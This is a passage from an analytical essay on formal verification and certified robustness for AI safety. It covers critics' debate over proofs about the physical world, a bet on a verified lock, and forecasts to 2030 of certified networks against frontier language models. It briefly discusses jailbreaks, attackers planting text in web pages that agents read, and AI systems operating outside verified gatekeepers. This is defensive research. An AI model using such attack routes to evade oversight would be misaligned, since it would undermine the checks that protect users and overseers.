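Language models are much further from this point, as the attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. A single successful attack disproves the claim that a model always refuses. Stronger provers also can't get around the limits on smoothing, such as the one on Chen and colleagues' certificate for prompts, because those limits are theorems. AI could still help by inventing networks that are both robust and easy to verify, but that is different from proving things about existing networks.

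### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The main critics of formal verification for AI safety accept that it works for ordinary software, but they argue that its supporters promise far more than that. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, begins by noting that proofs apply to symbols, not physical objects. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk, so even perfect code would leave most of it.

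Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every argument for safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI might predict the world well without giving people a model they can inspect, and because a verifier has to rule out every dangerous plan, while an attacker needs only one to work.

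Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, argued from the example of bridges that engineers know which equations apply and when they stop applying. A computer could prove that a bridge design follows the engineering rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. Another critic objected that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that a hostile designer could follow every rule and still build one that collapses. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful AI attackers, and concluded that the rules need to include a model of the attacker.

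Omohundro also claims that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist, citing a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. But the theorem covers only statements that follow from the chosen axioms. If those axioms misdescribe the machine or its attackers, the proof does not show that the real machine is safe.

### The DNA example

The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson answers that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody could supply the starting data either, since a map of just one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes.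 Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replies that the critics have misunderstood the proposal. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Hardware that detects tampering would erase the machine's cryptographic keys if someone tried to get around the check.

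This version is much more feasible, but it proves less than the one in the 2024 paper. The biologists who write the list have to judge what is harmful, and the proof shows only that the machine follows the list. The rule about email recipients works the same way. Omohundro also notes that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. The energy of a frictionless spring never changes, so an engineer can work out the farthest it could stretch without calculating its motion. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for the effects of a virus.

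Dickson also objects that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the actual machine. The factory might have added a hidden circuit, and a chatbot's users can't inspect the computer running it. Omohundro again proposes hardware that detects tampering. Ammann's plan for ARIA still lists this as an open problem, so the objection stands for now.

### What AI can contribute

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with world models or specifications, and thought major help would come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. Omohundro was more optimistic and in 2024 cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a mathematician with a doctorate by 2026. But that prediction concerns proofs, where Dickson already expected progress. Proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't require a model of a human body or a definition of harm.

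Hatfield-Dodds considers verifying the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond current tools, and dismisses proofs that ignore rounding. The first claim is too broad, since LipNeXt has two billion parameters and comes with certificates. But LipNeXt was designed to limit how much its output can change when its input changes, which the certificates require. They also assume exact arithmetic, so the objection about rounding applies to them. Omohundro agrees that verifying transformer weights is unlikely to be practical, so he proposes gatekeepers instead.

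Some supporters want AI to write verified software that would replace neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but doubts that such software could compete at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into provably safe code. Researchers could test this by checking whether verified programs start to match neural networks at tasks such as image recognition or conversation.

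Hatfield-Dodds also warns that an AI built only as a tool won't stay one. Somebody can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro would put gatekeepers between AI systems and anything dangerous, so that even an agent would need a valid proof to act. This works only if the agent has no other way to act, and Omohundro admits that AI systems hidden outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem.

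The two sides are closer on what to do next. Dickson expects verified code to be valuable for power plants and water treatment, and ARIA has chosen to start with the same kind of infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds favours a mixture of methods, as do Dalrymple and colleagues. The two sides still disagree about whether proofs can go beyond software to cover physical harm.

### A bet about locks

One part of that dispute is the subject of a bet. In a post also called *Provably Safe AI*, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed several projects to prepare for a time when AI attacks create demand for secure designs. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Many ordinary door locks open when someone inserts a specially filed key and taps it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would try to build the lock, or that the attempt would fail.

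Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a verified lock design and made at least three working copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and people who try to pick the lock may study it in advance. If such a lock exists, credible experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if they try and fail. At the odds offered, Goldhaber needed to think the project had only about a one in eleven chance of success to accept. The bet is a good test of Dickson's first objection, because a lock is a simple physical object with a clear purpose, and an attacker can still try anything the proof's model of the lock leaves out.

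## Extending the trends to frontier language models

Most certificates for large language models date from 2023 or later. That record is too short to extrapolate, so a forecast has to start from image classifiers and adjust for the differences. This forecast runs to the end of 2030. It assumes that no international pause stops developers from training larger models, and that research on certificates keeps its modest, mostly academic funding. All ranges and probabilities for 2030 are the author's rough estimates.

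### Image classifiers as a precedent

Image classifiers are the best precedent for language models because the proofs are the same. When Chen and colleagues adapted smoothing to text, the limit on what a single score can prove still held. Researchers have also used the same few image benchmarks since 2018, so progress is easy to measure.

The precedent of image classifiers is probably too favourable for two reasons. First, a small change to a picture rarely changes its correct label, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt. Second, image classifiers still do the same job as in 2018, while language models are now also used for long documents, tool use and tasks that last for days. A certificate for a language model therefore has to cover more each year to remain as useful.

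Extrapolating from vision may be too pessimistic, because part of the slow progress there may reflect small budgets. *LipNeXt* trained its largest network on two machines with eight processors each, while a frontier developer could afford thousands of such machines.

### Size and training compute

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the models' sizes. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), repeated rumours that GPT-6 would have about ten trillion parameters and that OpenAI's next model might read 1.5 million tokens at once. It puts GPT-4, which finished training four years earlier, at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters.

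Outsiders often revise such guesses. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov lowered an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion after Anthropic published new information about its training compute. Active parameters are those a model uses for any single token. Nesov assumes eight total parameters for each active one, which would put the total at 3.6 trillion.

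The table uses 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and ten trillion for a frontier model in 2026. The 2026 figure is a rumour, and if 3.6 trillion is closer, the ratios for that year fall by almost two-thirds.

| Certified networks | Size in 2023 | GPT-4 divided by that | Size in 2026 | 2026 frontier divided by that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, ImageNet | 83M | 22,000 | 2B | 5,000 |
| Lipschitz, any image set | 1.1B | 1,600 | 2B | 5,000 |
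| Bound propagation, yearly competition | 138M | 13,000 | 138M | 72,000 |

So the lag has shrunk for ImageNet networks and grown for bound propagation. A larger network does not always certify more pictures. The 1.1-billion-parameter network in the middle row, a version of SLL for Tiny ImageNet, certified 23.2% of pictures at radius 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0%. Randomized smoothing has no size lag, because it works with any model that can be queried.

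If the largest Lipschitz network keeps growing at a rate between those in the first two rows, it will have between 4 billion and 140 billion parameters by the end of 2030. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 25 billion.

Frontier models are harder to project. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Part of that growth came from longer runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Growth would then slow to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers make up for it with more processors. At these rates, four more years would multiply compute by 160 to 625. If model size grows with the square root of compute, a common rule of thumb, the largest models would have 130 to 250 trillion parameters.

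But model size doesn't have to grow with compute. Epoch AI explains that after GPT-4, developers were spending so much on running their models that training smaller ones on more text saved money. Size could therefore also stay at ten trillion. A middle estimate, which assumes that size repeats its growth of the last four years, is 56 trillion. Dividing that by 25 billion gives a ratio of about 2,200, less than half of today's 5,000. The extreme estimates of the ratio are about 70 and 57,000, so it is uncertain whether the ratio will rise or fall.

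The gap in training compute is wider than the gap in size. Training the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors. Even 500 passes at the processors' full rated speed would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

Neither comparison is a good guide to capability, however. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although some of them advanced the frontier. That number is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. It comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

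Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before it learns to do tasks. OpenAI published losses for 13 models, tested on its internal code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss leaves out whatever a model learns in later training, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four broader measures. Frontier models could therefore pull further ahead of certified networks even if the size ratio falls.

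### What a larger certified network gains

The LipNeXt results give a rough estimate of how much certified accuracy improves with model size. The table shows the change in certified accuracy, in percentage points, each time the number of parameters doubled. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 categories.

| Training pictures | Sizes compared | Radius 36/255 | Largest radius tested |
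|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64M, 256M | +1.0 | −1.3 (at 108/255) |
| CIFAR-10 and generated | 256M, 512M | +2.5 | +0.9 (at 108/255) |
| CIFAR-100 | 64M, 256M | +1.4 | +0.2 (at 108/255) |
| CIFAR-100 and generated | 256M, 512M | +4.0 | +0.8 (at 108/255) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64M, 256M | +1.5 | +1.4 (at 108/255) |
| ImageNet | 1B, 2B | +0.9 | +1.3 (at 1) |

Take ImageNet at radius 1, where the record is 22.4%. If every doubling adds 1.3 points, reaching 70% takes

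(70 − 22.4) ÷ 1.3 ≈ 37 doublings.

The network would then have nearly 3 × 10²⁰ parameters, about 27 million times the rumoured size of GPT-6. At the pace of the past three years, roughly one and a half doublings a year, it would arrive around 2050.

Frontier-scale compute would not shorten the wait by much. If a developer used 10²⁶ operations on such a network, about 23,000 times the estimate above, and put all the extra compute into making it larger, its size could double between 14 and 15 times. That would raise certified accuracy by about 19 percentage points, to 41%.

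The straight line is also suspect, because clean accuracy rose by only 0.8 points in the same doubling. If both trends continued, clean and certified accuracy would both be between 70% and 71% after 37 doublings. Every picture that the network labelled correctly would then need a certificate at radius 1, which no method has come close to achieving. Unless clean accuracy starts to rise faster, the gains in certified accuracy must shrink well before then. A power law, the usual shape of a scaling curve, includes such a slowdown. Doubling the size cut the share of pictures without a correct certified label from 78.9% to 77.6%, a relative fall of 1.6%. If every doubling has the same relative effect, reaching 70% certified accuracy takes 57 doublings.

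The line may also be too pessimistic. It rests on one pair of networks trained on the same photographs, and the table suggests that increasing a network's size helps more when it has more training data. On CIFAR-100 at 36/255, doubling the size added 4.0 points with generated pictures and 1.4 without. *LipNeXt* leaves training on large collections of captioned pictures to future work, which would be the obvious next step for a well-funded group. A straight line would also have failed to predict smoothing's jump in 2022, which came from better image generators.

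Better designs and more data have helped along with size, so the whole field's past rate of progress is probably a better guide than the rate per doubling. Four more years at 2.7 points a year would raise the record at radius 1 to 33%. A range of 25% to 47% allows for anything from stagnation to a large gain from data. The record for smoothing at the same radius has been 67.0% since 2022, and a reasonable range for 2030 is 67% to 79%.

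### What cheaper sampling buys

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or about 2,200-fold over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

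Prices fall much faster for new abilities than for old ones. When a model first reaches a given score, the price of matching it is falling at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition sets in. A safety detector that only has to answer "harmful" or "harmless" may not need the newest abilities, so the slower rate could be the better guide to its price. At that rate, the price would fall about 100-fold over three years.

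The next table applies both rates to the certification costs worked out earlier from 2026 prices.

| Job | 2026 | After three years at 4.7-fold | After three years at 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million runs of a small detector | $160 | $1.54 | $0.07 |
| 10,000 long answers, each with a judge | $834 | $8 | $0.38 |
| An agent's task with 1,000 certified actions | $5.5 million | $53,000 | $2,500 |

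By the end of 2029, a developer could afford a million-sample check on any important prompt, and perhaps on most prompts. A certificate would still cost much more than an ordinary answer, and certifying long agent tasks would cost too much for everyday use.

Using the savings to take more samples would hardly enlarge the radius, though. If 90% of a picture's noisy copies get the label "panda", smoothing certifies a radius of 1.265σ with 100,000 copies and would certify 1.282σ, or 1.3% more, with unlimited copies. The radius grows more when every copy gets the same label, from at most 3.8σ to at most 5.4σ with 2,200 times as many copies, but few pictures get a unanimous vote under strong noise.

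When masks hide a tenth of a prompt, the masking certificate needs about ten times as many samples to cover each additional token. A 2,200-fold increase in samples therefore raises the maximum from four tokens to seven. Certifying seven tokens would also require the detector to miss the harm in no more than one in 12 million masked copies of a harmful prompt, and to give no false alarms in about 220 million masked copies of a harmless one. With so little masking, no number of samples can certify even one token at a threshold of 0.5.

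### Longer inputs

The masking certificate has another problem that more spending would not solve. Its radius is a number of tokens that does not grow with the length of the text. Two tokens are a tenth of what the attacker wrote in a 20-token request, but less than one in 700,000 of the tokens in a 1.5-million-token text.

Suppose an attacker controls 500 tokens of a web page that an agent reads. Even with a perfect score on the original page, a certificate with a threshold of 0.5 requires the masks to hide all 500 tokens with a probability of at least one-half. Each token must then be hidden 99.86% of the time, which leaves about one token in 720 visible. In a text of 1.5 million tokens, the model would see roughly 2,100 scattered words or pieces of words. These might be enough to identify the subject, but not to do useful work with the document.

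### The four measures in 2030

The table combines these estimates. Accuracy lost is measured from BEiT's 88.6% on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Each range should contain the true value about 80% of the time. The range for the size ratio is narrower than the extremes above because those extremes require the fastest growth on one side and the slowest on the other.

| Measure | End of 2026 | Middle estimate for 2030 | Range for 2030 |
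|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model's size divided by the largest Lipschitz network's | 5,000 | 2,200 | 200–20,000 |
| Tokens an attacker may change anywhere in a prompt, at a threshold of 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0–10 |
| Accuracy lost at radius 1, Lipschitz networks | 66 points | 55 points | 42–64 points |
| Accuracy lost at radius 1, smoothing | 22 points | 17 points | 10–22 points |
| Model runs for one smoothing certificate | 10,000 to 1 million | 10,000 | 100 to 1 million |

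Three of the four measures are likely to hold steady or improve, but the fourth, coverage, is weak. The middle estimate of two tokens would be real progress, since Chen and colleagues got an average radius of zero at that threshold with masking. It would still leave out rewording, added text and nearly everything an attacker can write on a web page.

### What frontier developers use instead

Frontier developers do not appear to use certificates when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Neither their safety frameworks nor their 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models, seem to contain a certified radius or a certified accuracy.

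Those frameworks depend on tests of what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons. In one capability test, novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. Tests that attack the safeguards, like FAR.AI's, provide evidence of whether those safeguards hold.

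Proposals for slowing development have the same emphasis. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits for pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a milestone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company to verify its safety practices. A proof could in principle serve as one of Pachocki's milestones, but a guarantee against changes to two tokens wouldn't show whether a novice can get help with a weapon.

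### Trends that would have to break

Five changes could make the forecast too pessimistic. For each change, the table gives a sign that would let an outsider recognise it and the author's probability that the sign will appear by the end of 2030.

| Change | Measurable sign | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Models stay accurate under heavy noise | With nine-tenths of the tokens masked, a detector flags 95% of copies of harmful requests over 100 tokens long and under 1% of copies of harmless ones | 40% |
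| Proofs use more than one number about the model | A certified radius for text at least twice the limit for proofs that use only the score | 35% |
| Attention gets tight bounds | A language model with a billion parameters predicts tokens within 5 points of an ordinary one, and half of its predictions have a one-run certificate against any single-word replacement | 10% |
| Threat models include paraphrase | A formally defined set contains 95% of the rewordings that hostile testers write, and a certificate covers the whole set | 5% |
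| AI systems do the research | The Lipschitz record on ImageNet at radius 1 rises by over 5 points a year for two years, through methods that AI devised | 45% |

Accuracy under noise has jumped once before, when diffusion models arrived in vision. A detector that met the sign in the table would have a score of 0.95, enough to certify five changed tokens at a threshold of 0.5. Language models are getting better at a closely related skill, predicting text they haven't been shown, which pretraining loss measures. But Cheng and colleagues' model lost half of its exam accuracy when it was given only a tenth of the question. A model that guesses too freely at missing text may also find harm in innocent requests, so the limit on false alarms is the harder half of the test to meet.

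Proofs that draw on more information already exist for images, but the best-known one runs about 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing. Falling prices could matter most here. Even at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, they would offset a hundredfold increase in cost in about three years. For text, nobody has yet shown that the extra calculations Chen and colleagues propose are manageable for prompts of realistic length.

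The evidence on attention is discouraging. When Newhouse and colleagues limited a small language model's Lipschitz constant to 10, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell by almost half. *LipNeXt* replaces attention with shifts, which would work on text as well as on images, but each shift moves information by only one position, so 32 blocks can carry it only 32 words. Longer shifts also preserve distances, and if the shift doubled with every block, 21 blocks could span 1.5 million tokens. The shifts would still be the same for every text, whereas attention lets a model choose which earlier words matter for the current one. That flexibility is probably a large part of why transformers work so well, but it also makes them hard to bound.

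A formal definition of paraphrase is the least likely change, because it requires more than better mathematics. Synonym lists, boxes around embeddings and sets of machine-written rewordings all leave out attacks that people can easily think of. Someone might define paraphrase well enough for a narrow subject, such as questions to a bank's chatbot, but for open-ended requests a hostile tester can invent a new code or story that the definition didn't anticipate. The probability is above zero mainly because AI systems may become much better than people at describing meaning formally.

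Automated research is the most likely change and could bring about some of the others. AI has already written machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures and helped two people build a competitive verifier in two months. Anthropic writes that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities needed for this work are improving rapidly. Certified accuracy is also a convenient target for an automated researcher because a program can score every attempt, and 500 passes with the largest LipNeXt would take about six days on a single eight-processor machine.

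The probability is still below one-half because developers may direct most automated research at capabilities. The theorems that limit smoothing would also still constrain better researchers.

Success in automating research would raise the other four probabilities, so multiplying them all would understate the chance of several happening together. A guarantee that covers ordinary jailbreaks needs the definition of paraphrase and at least one of the three technical advances above it in the table. The author estimates about a 3% chance of such a guarantee by the end of 2030. The chance that some frontier developer publishes a certified figure of any kind in a system card by then is much higher, perhaps 30%, because the figure could describe a small detector or the program that checks an agent's permissions.
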